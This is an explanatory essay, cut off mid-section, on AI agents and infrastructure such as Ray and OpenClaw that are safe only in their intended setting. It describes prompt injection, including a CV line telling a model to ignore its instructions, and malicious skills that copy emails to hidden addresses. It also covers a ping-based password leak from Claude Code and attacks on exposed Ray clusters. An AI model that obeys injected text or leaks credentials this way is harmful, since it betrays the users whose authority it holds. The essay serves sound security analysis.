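# AI agent tools that are safe only in the setting they were designed for

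## How safety can depend on the setting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software carries it out. The model may choose to read a file, then run a command, then use the output to choose another step, until it finishes the job or stops without finishing. Engineers call the ordinary software a framework or harness. It feeds text to the model, runs the tools the model selects, stores notes between sessions and applies any limits on what the agent may access.

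Many agents and agent tools are safe only under certain conditions, such as when one trusted person gives all the orders or no outsider can reach the machine. If someone runs the software where those conditions don't hold, it can do harm even though nobody has altered it.

### The terms

In an invented example, a software company publishes a bookkeeping agent that takes typed messages, looks things up in a ledger and makes payments. A bookkeeper at a small firm installs it on her laptop and connects it to the firm's bank account. The company is the maker, which is whoever designs and publishes the tool (volunteers can be makers too). The bookkeeper is the deployer, who installs, configures and runs it for some purpose. The deployment context is the users, network, permissions and purpose with which the tool actually runs. Here, one user runs the agent on one laptop, with access to one bank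 account, to pay the firm's bills. If the firm later lets customers write to the same agent about refunds, it is repurposing the tool, which means using it in a deployment context other than the one its maker assumed.

The agent's access to the bank account is delegated authority, a set of permissions it holds on its owner's behalf. The bank pays when it receives a valid login, but it cannot tell a payment the bookkeeper wanted from one that somebody else talked the agent into, so anyone who can steer the agent can use her account. This makes the trust boundary important. It is the line between the people or systems a tool obeys or believes and those it must check. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat all text entering an agent, and every action it takes, as crossing a trust boundary, and they find that most current frameworks leave these crossings unguarded.

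Outsiders usually steer an agent by prompt injection, which means supplying text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him, and the model may well do so. Programmers can fix a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to abandon the idea if that harm would be unacceptable.

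A maker who knows that a tool's safety depends on its setting can document this or build in a protection. Intended-use documentation describes where and how to use a tool, but the software does not enforce it. An enforced default is a protection that is on from installation and stays on unless someone deliberately removes it. The accounting agent might come with a page warning against letting customers write to it, but the page protects only deployers who read and follow it. Or the agent might by default refuse to pay any account that the bookkeeper has not approved by hand.

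### What a safety claim promises

A safety property is a statement that a certain harm will not happen if certain assumptions hold, whether or not those assumptions are stated. For the bookkeeper, the harm is a payment to someone the firm does not owe. The assumptions are that every message comes from her, that nobody else can access the laptop, and that she wants only to pay the firm's debts.

If A is false, the statement no longer applies, but harm doesn't necessarily follow. The agent could be open to customers for years and never pay a stranger, because nobody tries to make it do so or because the model refuses. However, the firm has lost its reason to expect this, and nothing alerts it to the loss, because the program runs exactly as before.

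A can become false through a change of users, of network or of purpose. When customers begin writing to the agent, the users have changed. The maker drew the trust boundary around one person, and the firm has let a crowd inside it. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, rests on the same one-operator assumption. A change of network can happen with no new user in mind at all. Suppose the firm moves the agent to a rented server so that the bookkeeper can work from home. If the program never asked for a password, because on the laptop nobody else could reach it, then anyone who finds the server can now give it orders. (Companies that test the hacking skills of AI models lean on the network too, when they switch off safeguards inside a test range that they take to be isolated.)

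A tool can become unsafe without an outsider's involvement if its authorized user changes what it is used for. The bookkeeper could decide to steal from the firm, and the agent would follow the bookkeeper's orders as designed. A program that finds weaknesses in computers works as well on a stranger's network as on that of a client who has given signed permission. Better checks on who gives the orders would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the person misusing the tool is authorized to use it.

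A small calculation with made-up figures shows how much the users alone can matter. Suppose the agent obeys a hostile message with chance q, a share p of incoming messages is hostile, and n messages arrive, each independent of the rest. A given message leads to a harmful act with chance pq and passes harmlessly with chance 1 − pq. All n pass harmlessly with chance (1 − pq)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful act is

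1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

Suppose one message in a hundred is hostile (p = 0.01), the agent is fooled by one hostile message in twenty (q = 0.05), and 1,000 messages arrive. Each message then has a one in 2,000 chance of causing a harmful act, and the chance of at least one harmful act is about 39%. If the bookkeeper is the only user, p is zero, so the chance of harm is also zero, whatever the value of q. The model is equally easy to fool in both settings. Making it ten times harder to fool lowers the 39% to about 5%, but the chance returns to 39% if the service receives 10,000 messages.

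The formula understates the risk when an attacker learns from each refusal, because q then rises as he goes, and overstates it when he sends a thousand copies of one failed message, which amount to little more than a single try. Also, p = 0 only for an agent that reads nothing except the bookkeeper's own words. Once she asks it to open a supplier's invoice, it also reads text the supplier wrote.

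### Ariane 5

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software carried over from the older Ariane 4.

Two identical units measured the rocket's motion. One routine in their software aligned the sensors before launch and was not needed in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could restart an interrupted countdown without a long wait, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the programme kept it, presumably on the view that working software should be left alone.

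The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values small. That was true on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number overflowed, and both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The main computer then interpreted their diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

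In the terms above, A was a ceiling on early horizontal velocity and H was the shutdown. Nobody checked A against the new rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so no test included it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought a "declaration of limitation", a written statement of the conditions in which the unit works, would have revealed the mismatch. It told the programme to search all flight software for implicit assumptions. In its press release *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to follow every recommendation and to switch the alignment routine off after lift-off.

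The parallel is imperfect. No attacker was feeding numbers to the rocket, and its new trajectory made the failure inevitable, whereas an exposed agent may never meet an attacker. But although the software had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, the Board still blamed the loss on "specification and design errors" in the software. It also noted that partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect.

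### Whether safety belongs to the model

Developers train language models, unlike rocket software, to refuse harmful requests. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that developers mostly can't rely on these refusals to keep a model safe in every setting. Their main example is the phishing email, which reads like an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too.

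More generally, whether an output does harm often depends on how it is used, and a person with bad intentions can hide that from the model. Even a well-trained model then lacks the information it needs to decide correctly. A model strict enough to refuse the fraudster will also refuse the marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where the outputs arrive, in mail scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also suspect that people keep believing safety is a property of models because the belief is convenient. If it were true, a company would owe damages only when its model's guarantee failed, and nobody would have to work out how to divide responsibility for misuse.

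Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their claim that AI safety is not a model property. They apply it mainly to misuse and expect it to hold less strongly for accidents and prompt injection. They also grant that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful in any context, and that training models to refuse to produce it is important. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, still objected to the slogan, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment context, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose. Given these concessions, the two sides largely agree, but they differ over how much of a model's safety remains when its setting changes, which can be measured.

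The phishing example also concerns a model that answers a single request. An agent often sees more, such as a whole folder of files or the results of its own earlier steps, so it has more information to judge by. It also has more authority that others could misuse. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, accordingly defines what it tests as a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment.

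Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (*AgentTrap*, 2026) ran a test of this kind on skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a job. Users download them from marketplaces, code repositories and blog posts. The researchers set 141 ordinary tasks. The installed skill was harmless in 50 of them and hid an attack in the other 91, such as an email template that secretly copied each message to an undisclosed address. Ten of the malicious skills came from a public marketplace, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. Everything ran in a sandbox with fake credentials and dummy servers, and an attack counted as a success only if the record of the run matched a sign of harm chosen beforehand.

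Each model ran as a plain agent with a minimal set of tools. Some ran again inside a full framework, with the same tasks, sandbox and judging. Two Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the results on the 91 hostile tasks were as follows.

| Model and surroundings | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked it | Neither, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain agent | 17 | 30 | 44 |
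| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code with a "solo developer" profile | 31 | 52 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku, plain agent | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |

Sonnet fell for nearly twice as many attacks inside Claude Code as it did with the plain agent, and it also blocked nearly twice as many. Both counts could rise because so many of the plain runs had ended in neither outcome. Among the runs that ended in a clear success or block, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with the plain agent and 37% in Claude Code. For Haiku the share was 96% in both settings, but 56 of its plain runs were inconclusive, so that comparison is shaky. The framework seems to have changed how often the model encountered an attack much more than how it reacted. Zhuang and colleagues call their benchmark "diagnostic rather than causal", and we cannot tell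 from the counts which component had which effect.

The "solo developer" profile is a pair of standing notes from an imaginary user who authorises destructive commands in advance and does not want the agent to ask for confirmation. With the notes loaded, blocks dropped from 56 to 52 out of 91 tasks, and successful attacks also dropped, by two. The researchers see a material effect of the user's environment, but the effect is surprisingly small given how reckless the notes are.

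These findings give some support to the objection that a well-trained model carries part of its safety into any setting. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 128 attack scenarios on three frameworks, supports it too. Attacks on MiniMax M3 succeeded in 31% of runs on its worst framework, while attacks on Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 55% on its best. A good model therefore appears to help in every setting, but the framework can also make a large difference. In the same experiment, attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded about four times as often on OpenClaw (54.7%) as on Nanobot (12.6%).

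*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller effects. Over 60,112 evaluations of six models, the type of framework explained 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, and two of the three frameworks changed the average score by no more than two percentage points compared with the bare model. The tests scored answers to questions about topics such as bias and flattery, but an agent with a bank account can go wrong in ways that such questions can't test. The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On the flattery questions, one framework made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

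In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four GPT models 50 requests for more toxic or corrosive compounds, with and without science frameworks around the models. A framework called DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 72%. The rate rose by 46 points for GPT-5.5 and 18 points for GPT-5.6-Luna, but did not rise for GPT-6-Luna, whose safety training seemed to carry over to the framework. It carried over less well when an automated attacker reworded each request based on the model's previous replies. GPT-6-Luna's rate was then 2% on its own and between 8% and 30% inside the five frameworks. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on coding tasks and found that the choice of framework mattered more for stronger models, because weaker ones were vulnerable in every framework.

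In the notation of the bookkeeper's example, training lowers q, sometimes by a lot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, accepts this but does not base a guarantee on it, because instructions in everyday language are ambiguous about what they authorise, and a model may act differently from one run to the next or after a small change in its input. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program, giving it only the permissions its task needs, and having separate software check each action against an explicit policy before it happens. One of its eleven case studies describes a gap in such checks. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran ping, a routine network test, without asking.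 Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore make it use ping to leak passwords.

This kind of guarantee also holds only if the policy is right, the checking software works, and every action passes through the check. An engineer can inspect an installation for all three conditions, but nobody can inspect a model's responses to messages that haven't been written yet. A deployer can also break any of these conditions without changing the model.

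## Ray: a computing framework built for trusted networks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a computation over many machines. AI developers use it to prepare data, train models and run them for customers, on anything from one laptop to thousands of servers. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and was developed further by Anyscale, a company that sells a hosted version. The project has since joined the PyTorch Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* reports more than 237 million downloads.

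Ray is a computing framework, not an agent, and it contains no language model that might refuse a harmful request. The safety of a Ray installation depends on ordinary software and the setting in which it runs, and until November 2025 it depended nearly entirely on the setting.

### Why anyone who reaches Ray can run code

A group of machines running Ray together is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. To train a model, a developer sends the cluster a job, which is a web request containing a command. Ray runs the command on nodes with free processors. The request goes to the Jobs API, which normally shares port 8265 with the dashboard, a web page for monitoring the cluster. A port is a numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. For years Ray did not check who sent these requests, so anyone who could connect to that port could run any program with the cluster's permissions.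 Those permissions can be broad, because a training cluster needs a company's data and often holds passwords for its databases and cloud accounts.

*Security*, a page of Ray's official documentation, states that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it" and does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder. The Jobs API is the most obvious way for an attacker to run code, but other parts of the dashboard also accept commands, and Ray packs Python objects for transport in a format that can carry code.

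According to the same page, Ray relies on whoever supplies the machines to keep the cluster on a controlled network, and on developers to submit only code they trust. Ray does not isolate jobs from one another, so a company with two teams that should not see each other's work must run two clusters. Preventing outsiders from running code on a cluster depends on a firewall or private network that keeps them from reaching it.

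Some users noticed early that Ray did little to restrict access. One of them, running version 2.6 on a few GPU machines, asked about it on Ray's forum under the heading *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*. Ray had no login, and the user could find no way to limit which of a machine's network connections Ray listened on.

### The dispute of 2023

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Each received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Anyscale, which makes Ray, responded on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had by then fixed four of the vulnerabilities, but it declined to fix the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, which was Ray's lack of a login.

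Anyscale described even the four issues it had fixed as bugs rather than vulnerabilities. One of them allowed a person to make the dashboard run code by sending it a malformed web address. Anyone who can send that address to the dashboard can also submit a job containing the same code, so the bug gives them no new ability. That reasoning holds if everyone who can reach the dashboard is authorized to use it.

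Anyscale said the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug", because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. The company had considered adding a login but decided against it because it feared users would trust it too much and neglect the security of the surrounding network. It acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer of security, which it did two years later.

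According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Bishop Fox consultant Berenice Flores Garcia warned that an outsider could submit and delete jobs, take over every node and try to collect the credentials that Amazon's cloud issues to its servers. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of the vulnerability entry kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

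### What "disputed" status did to scanners

NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records the vendor's view that the report is irrelevant because the documentation restricts Ray to strictly controlled networks. The entry is labelled "Disputed", which means that the people who run the catalogue take no side on which party is right.

The dispute still had a practical effect. Most companies don't read the catalogue themselves but run a scanner, which lists the software components they use and looks each one up. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024 by the Israeli company Oligo Security, reports that many scanners ignore disputed entries and that Google's open-source vulnerability database did not contain this one. Industry experts who spoke to Oligo's researchers had never heard of the flaw. Oligo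 called it a "shadow vulnerability", and both the flaw and the attacks that exploited it became known as ShadowRay.

Oligo sells software that monitors programs while they run, so it has a commercial reason to stress what scanners miss. The scanners' behaviour was also defensible. A tool that reads a list of components can detect that a company uses Ray 2.8, but not whether a firewall protects it. It would raise the same alarm for a sealed cluster as for an open one, and until late 2025 there was no version with a login for it to recommend. Suppressing the entry spared careful deployers a false alarm, but it also left careless ones without a warning, and they had no other prompt to check.

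Coverage has since improved. Google's OSV database now lists the flaw as *CVE-2023-48022*, flagged as disputed, and GitLab includes it in the advisories its dependency scanner uses.

### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

Oligo Security found clusters where strangers had been submitting jobs. Most were mining cryptocurrency for the intruders on expensive processors that the owners had rented or bought. One mining account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its pool. The intruders could also read any data on the machines, including database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Stripe and Slack. With write access to training machines, they could also have tampered with models, though Oligo's report gives no instance of this.

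The often repeated claim that exploitation lasted seven months is an inference. The first miner Oligo noticed dates from 21 February 2024. Public records showed that the address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023, and Oligo wrote only that the breach "might have started" then, twelve weeks before the CVE appeared.

Its estimate that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars is also a poor measure of what anyone lost, because it covers computing power that "might have been compromised", priced at the public rate. The most expensive machines cost about $858,000 a year to rent from Amazon, so a billion dollars would pay for roughly 1,160 of them for a year.

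Anyscale told TechTarget that none of its customers had reported malicious activity it could connect to the flaw. Those customers use the hosted service, which always had a login, so the statement doesn't cover people running the free version. Anyscale offered those people a program, described in its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available*, that asks an outside server to try the cluster's ports and reports whether any answered. Anyscale warned that the program could miss an open port behind unusual routing, and that an open port might belong to something other than Ray or might require a login. The company consistently referred to the victims' clusters as misconfigured, which puts the fault with the people who deployed them.

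### The botnet of 2025

In November 2025, two of the same researchers reported a larger operation in *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). The intruders first sent jobs to many addresses at once. Each job contained one command, to contact a server the intruders were watching, so they could see which machines ran strangers' code. They then got a list of live nodes from Ray's scheduler and used the scheduler to start their program on every one. When an attempt failed, they read the error message on the dashboard and corrected the next attempt. Leftover comments in their code suggest that a language model wrote much of it.

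The intruders used about 60% of the processors so that the owners' work kept running, and they disguised their programs with the names of ordinary system processes. They also shut down miners belonging to rival gangs. Captured clusters searched for more clusters, so the operation spread by itself. One victim had more than a thousand nodes, with a rental price above $3 million a year. A shared drive on another server held 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data. GitLab removed the intruders' account on 5 November after a report from Oligo, and they moved to GitHub five days later. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. An abstract for a June 2026 conference talk, published by OWASP (2026), describes the campaign as still active.

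Lumelsky and Elbaz agree with Anyscale about how the intrusions worked, writing that the intruders "just used Ray's features as designed". They object that a known route into running systems stayed open for two years because Anyscale had classed it as a feature.

### What a count of exposed servers proves

According to the 2025 report, more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, compared with "the few thousand" in 2024. These figures come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to internet addresses and records the responses. They are worth examining closely because the case for changing the default depends partly on them.

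Each entry in such a count is an address where something responded the way a Ray dashboard does. It represents a victim only if it is a real cluster that accepts jobs without a login or proxy blocking them, and an intruder has found and used it. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that they confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, and that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract and study attackers.

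Decoys can far outnumber real servers in a count like this. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that in early 2024 Shodan showed more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a program for sharing documents within a company, of which about 4,000 were genuine. If the proportion were the same for Ray, only about 3,800 of the 230,000 exposed servers would be real. There is no particular reason to think it is the same, but the example shows how uncertain the count is.

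The figures for 2024 do not agree with each other either. Oligo Security reported thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, which is consistent if a typical cluster has about ten machines. Its researchers then told TechTarget that they had seen about 500 exposed addresses. Two days after Oligo's report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 hosts with an exposed dashboard, using the company's own scan data. Censys also saw a login page on 77% of them. Ray had no login page at the time, so the page must have belonged to other software, perhaps in some cases a proxy guarding the dashboard.

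Scanners also differ in what they find. Durumeric (2025), in a paper on Censys's own system, estimates that Censys finds 33% to 170% more live services than its competitors and describes them more accurately. The rise from 315 or 500 to 230,000 therefore combines a real increase of unknown size, a change of scanner, and an unknown number of decoys. Regardless of these totals, the job histories and stolen credentials that Oligo examined firmly establish that companies lost control of real clusters.

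Before version 2.52, an attacker could take over the laptop of a developer who ran Ray without exposing it to outside connections, if the developer visited a malicious web page. In this attack, called DNS rebinding, the attacker changes which machine the page's domain name refers to, so the browser sends requests to Ray on the laptop as if it were the attacker's site. Ray checked how each request identified its sender in order to block browsers, but a page can change that identification in Firefox and Safari, according to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025). In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

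This counts against Anyscale's position more than the 230,000 figure does. The laptop's owner had followed the documentation and put Ray behind a boundary, but the attack got past it through the browser. Requiring a secret that the malicious page did not know should have stopped the attack.

### The login arrives, switched off

Three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025) announced the promised login for Ray 2.52 in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. The login requires every node and user program to send a token, a secret string, with each request, and Ray drops requests without it. The check covers the dashboard and communication between nodes as well as the Jobs API.

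Saglam wrote that the feature would "ship as an opt-out", which would mean it was on unless the user turned it off, but users had to turn it on. On 26 November the company VulnCheck filed a new CVE for this default, crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rates it 9.3 out of 10. The entry lasted six days before the catalogue's administrators ruled that it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and overlapped with the disputed entry from 2023, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*. GitHub's separate advisory on the same default remained in place after the ruling, as OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) shows.

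The ruling relies heavily on the maker's documentation. If the maker has written that a product is only for trusted networks, the ruling treats a missing login on an untrusted network as outside the product's intended use, and therefore not a flaw in the product. Yet the 2023 entry, which is based on the same missing login, remains in place with its label.

The default has been moving since. A copy of Ray's *Token Authentication* from May 2026 still gives "disabled" as the standard setting. By mid-November 2026 Ray's documentation had the login on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and announced the same for all clusters from 2.61. The way a user starts Ray makes a difference in the meantime:

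| Version | Ray started from a Python script on one machine | Head node started by hand, no token present |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | No login unless the user asks for one | No login unless the user asks for one |
| 2.59 | Ray creates a token and requires it | Ray starts without a login and prints a warning |
| 2.61 | Ray creates a token and requires it | Ray refuses to start and explains how to create a token |

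The right-hand column matters most because it covers starting a head node by hand, which is how people build a multi-machine cluster on a network. In that case, version 2.59 still only prints a warning, though at a moment when the user is more likely to read it. Only version 2.61 has a fully enforced default. A user can still run without a login, but must set a variable to "disabled" on every node and every client, and the head node logs that anyone who can reach its ports can run code.

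### The maker's argument and the critics' argument

Anyscale argues that because Ray is built to run submitted code, it cannot determine which code should run, so somebody has to decide who may submit it. The deployer already does this by controlling access to its network, and unlike Ray's maker, it knows who works there and which machines they use. A firewall also covers every channel into the cluster, including ones nobody has thought about, while a login protects only the channels where a programmer remembered to require it.

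Ray's token does not make a cluster safe to put on the internet, though a user who sees a password prompt may think it does. By default the token crosses the network unencrypted, so anyone able to listen in can copy it. It never expires, and everyone on a cluster shares the same one. Ray's developers still tell users that it does not replace a controlled network. Oligo Security reports that Anyscale regarded the lack of a login as a problem to fix later, and had put off adding one because the work was complicated and could break existing installations. The instructions for Ray 2.61 support this account, since every node, client and monitoring tool needs the token, and a machine without it can't join.

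The false-comfort argument is about quantities, and a little algebra shows what it requires. Suppose a share e of clusters ends up reachable from the internet, and that without a login an attacker takes every one he can reach. Now add a login that he gets past with chance b, and let the share of reachable clusters change to e′ because owners have grown careless. He can then take a share e′b. The login does harm overall only if e′b is larger than e, that is, if

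e′/e > 1/b.

If the login fails one time in ten, owners would have to expose ten times as many clusters to cancel its benefit. Anyscale estimated neither the failure rate nor the increase in exposed clusters. The attackers in both campaigns sent the same jobs to every cluster they could reach and kept those that responded. Against that method, a machine-generated token should fail far less often than one time in ten. Anyscale's argument is stronger for a patient attacker who is already inside the network and can read its traffic.

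The critics argue that deployers are likely to expose Ray by mistake. Its users are mostly machine learning specialists who want a job to run and may never have configured a firewall. Oligo Security found that widely used templates for setting up Ray in the cloud made the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections. It also notes that Ray's own guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across servers, encouraged people to expose the dashboard, so a deployer could follow one page of the official documentation and violate another. The mistake was foreseeable in 2023 and common knowledge by March 2024. A deployer who makes it loses control of the whole cluster and every password stored there, while preventing it requires some engineering by the maker and some inconvenience for other users.

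An exposed Ray cluster trains models just as well as a sealed one, so its owner has no reason to look for the mistake. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, recommends a security principle called fail-safe defaults, which means denying access by default and listing who may enter, rather than allowing access by default and listing who may not. If someone forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user is turned away and complains, and somebody fixes it, but nobody complains if someone forgets to block an intruder. Forgetting the firewall on Ray up to version 2.51 drew no complaints for the same reason, whereas forgetting the token on version 2.61 stops the cluster from starting.

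Governments took up the idea in April 2023, seven months before the dispute over Ray. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, voluntary guidance that asks makers to ship products "secure by default", meaning safe against common attacks as delivered and without extra charge. The agencies object to the hardening guide, the document in which a maker lists what a customer must do to make a product safe. They would have makers write a "loosening guide", which lists the protections a customer may remove and the risk of removing each. Ray's documentation has made roughly this passage. The security page of 2023 told users what to build around Ray, and the instructions for 2.61 include a section on how to opt out of the login. (The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar idea a legal duty for many products.)

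The two arguments conflict less than the parties' tone suggests. The case for isolation includes only two objections to a login that is on by default: it might give false comfort, and the change would take work. Anyscale accepted the login as an extra layer as early as 2023. Oligo tells deployers that "the technical burden of securing open source is yours" and puts a trusted network first on its list of advice. They disagreed about who should bear the consequences of a mistake until deployers learned better, and the critics have the stronger argument on that point. The maker could protect thousands of deployers with one change, while each deployer could protect only itself, and only if it knew that it had to.

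### Redis and MongoDB

Two widely used databases went through the same change earlier. Redis keeps data in memory for fast access, and its documentation describes it as a tool for trusted clients in trusted environments. Its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended the lack of protection in a November 2015 post, *A few things about Redis security*. He argued that nearly all users ran Redis in a sealed environment, and that security features would make it more complex for them to benefit only a few. He also showed in the post how an outsider could use an open Redis server to plant a login key and take over the machine.

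Redis 3.2, released in 2016, introduced protected mode. If Redis runs with its standard settings and no password, it answers only connections from the same computer. Anyone connecting from elsewhere gets an error message with an explanation of the problem and ways to fix it. A deployer who needs remote access therefore learns of the restriction immediately and has to choose how to allow it. OpenClaw's developers have also changed their login default.

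MongoDB, a document database, did not require a password by default, and many installations accepted connections from anywhere. In January 2017, extortionists deleted the data from tens of thousands of them and left ransom demands. MongoDB's Linux packages had accepted only local connections by default since version 2.6, but other installation methods did not have this restriction. Version 3.6, released late that year, extended it to all of them but still did not require a password.

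In July 2015 John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, counted nearly 30,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone. In July 2020 Catalin Cimpanu reported for ZDNet that a single extortionist had left ransom notes on 22,900 MongoDB databases without a password, about 47% of all those reachable online. In 2022, six years after Redis introduced protected mode, Censys found about 350,000 Redis servers reachable online, and anyone could access about 39,000 of them.

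These numbers are weak evidence of what the defaults achieved. One MongoDB figure comes from a full scan, while the 22,900 for 2020 counts only one criminal's victims, so the true total for that year may be higher. Even a clear fall between years could have several causes, because the extortion frightened owners into closing their servers, cloud companies tightened their network settings, and the number of installations changed. Old versions also stay in use for years, and a new default doesn't protect them. The later figures do show that many servers remain open after a default changes, either because they are old or because someone removed the protection.

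*Decoy Databases*, by Song, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, suggests that those servers still attract attention. The researchers ran 278 fake databases for 20 days in March and April 2024. About 3,000 IP addresses scanned the simpler ones, which the researchers consider fairly low, but attempts to guess passwords were persistent. A login that someone has chosen badly may soon be guessed, so Ray's generated token is the better design in this respect.

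A better test would compare versions within a single scan. If MongoDB 3.6 servers were exposed much less often than 3.4 servers of a similar age, installed in similar ways, the default would be the most likely explanation, though people who upgrade promptly may also be more likely to configure firewalls. Ray's move to version 2.61 allows a similar comparison, but it will need better data than the 2024 scans provided, because Censys could not tell which version of Ray was running on any of the 315 exposed dashboards it found.

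## OpenClaw on the open internet

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised trademark concerns. Two days later he changed the name to OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agent platforms by their design, reports that by 3 March OpenClaw had more stars on GitHub than any other software project.

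OpenClaw was designed for an even smaller setting than Ray's private network. Its early login rules were safe only when no one except the owner could reach the machine running it. Within weeks of the first release with a web control panel, thousands of people were running it on servers that anyone could reach.

### What the gateway can reach

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a program that runs all the time and passes messages between the other parts. Suppose the owner asks for a file over WhatsApp. An adapter checks the sender and hands the message to the gateway, which queues it for the agent. The agent gives the model the message, along with its own notes and the earlier conversation, and the model may reply with a command to run. The gateway passes the command to a process on the owner's machine, which checks it against a list of allowed commands and then runs it. *A Security Analysis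 of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes this design and notes that commands run outside the sandbox have full access to files and running programs.

The gateway also serves the control panel, a web page where the owner manages settings and connected accounts. Pluto Security's *Moltbot(Clawdbot) in the Wild* explains that the agent may reach email, calendars, chat accounts and a browser already logged in to other sites, depending on what the owner has connected. OpenClaw does little to divide up this delegated authority. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such agents run with every privilege of the person who starts them and have no internal barrier to contain a fault in one component.

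Anyone who got past the gateway's login could read the owner's secrets. The request config.get returned the whole configuration file in plain text, including keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the gateway's own password, and tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack. Another request, chat.history, returned the owner's conversations with the assistant. In *Caught in the Wild*, written for the company Pillar Security, Fogel and Cohen (2026) traced config.get back to its original code and found that it had never hidden the keys, password or tokens.

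### How strangers passed for the owner

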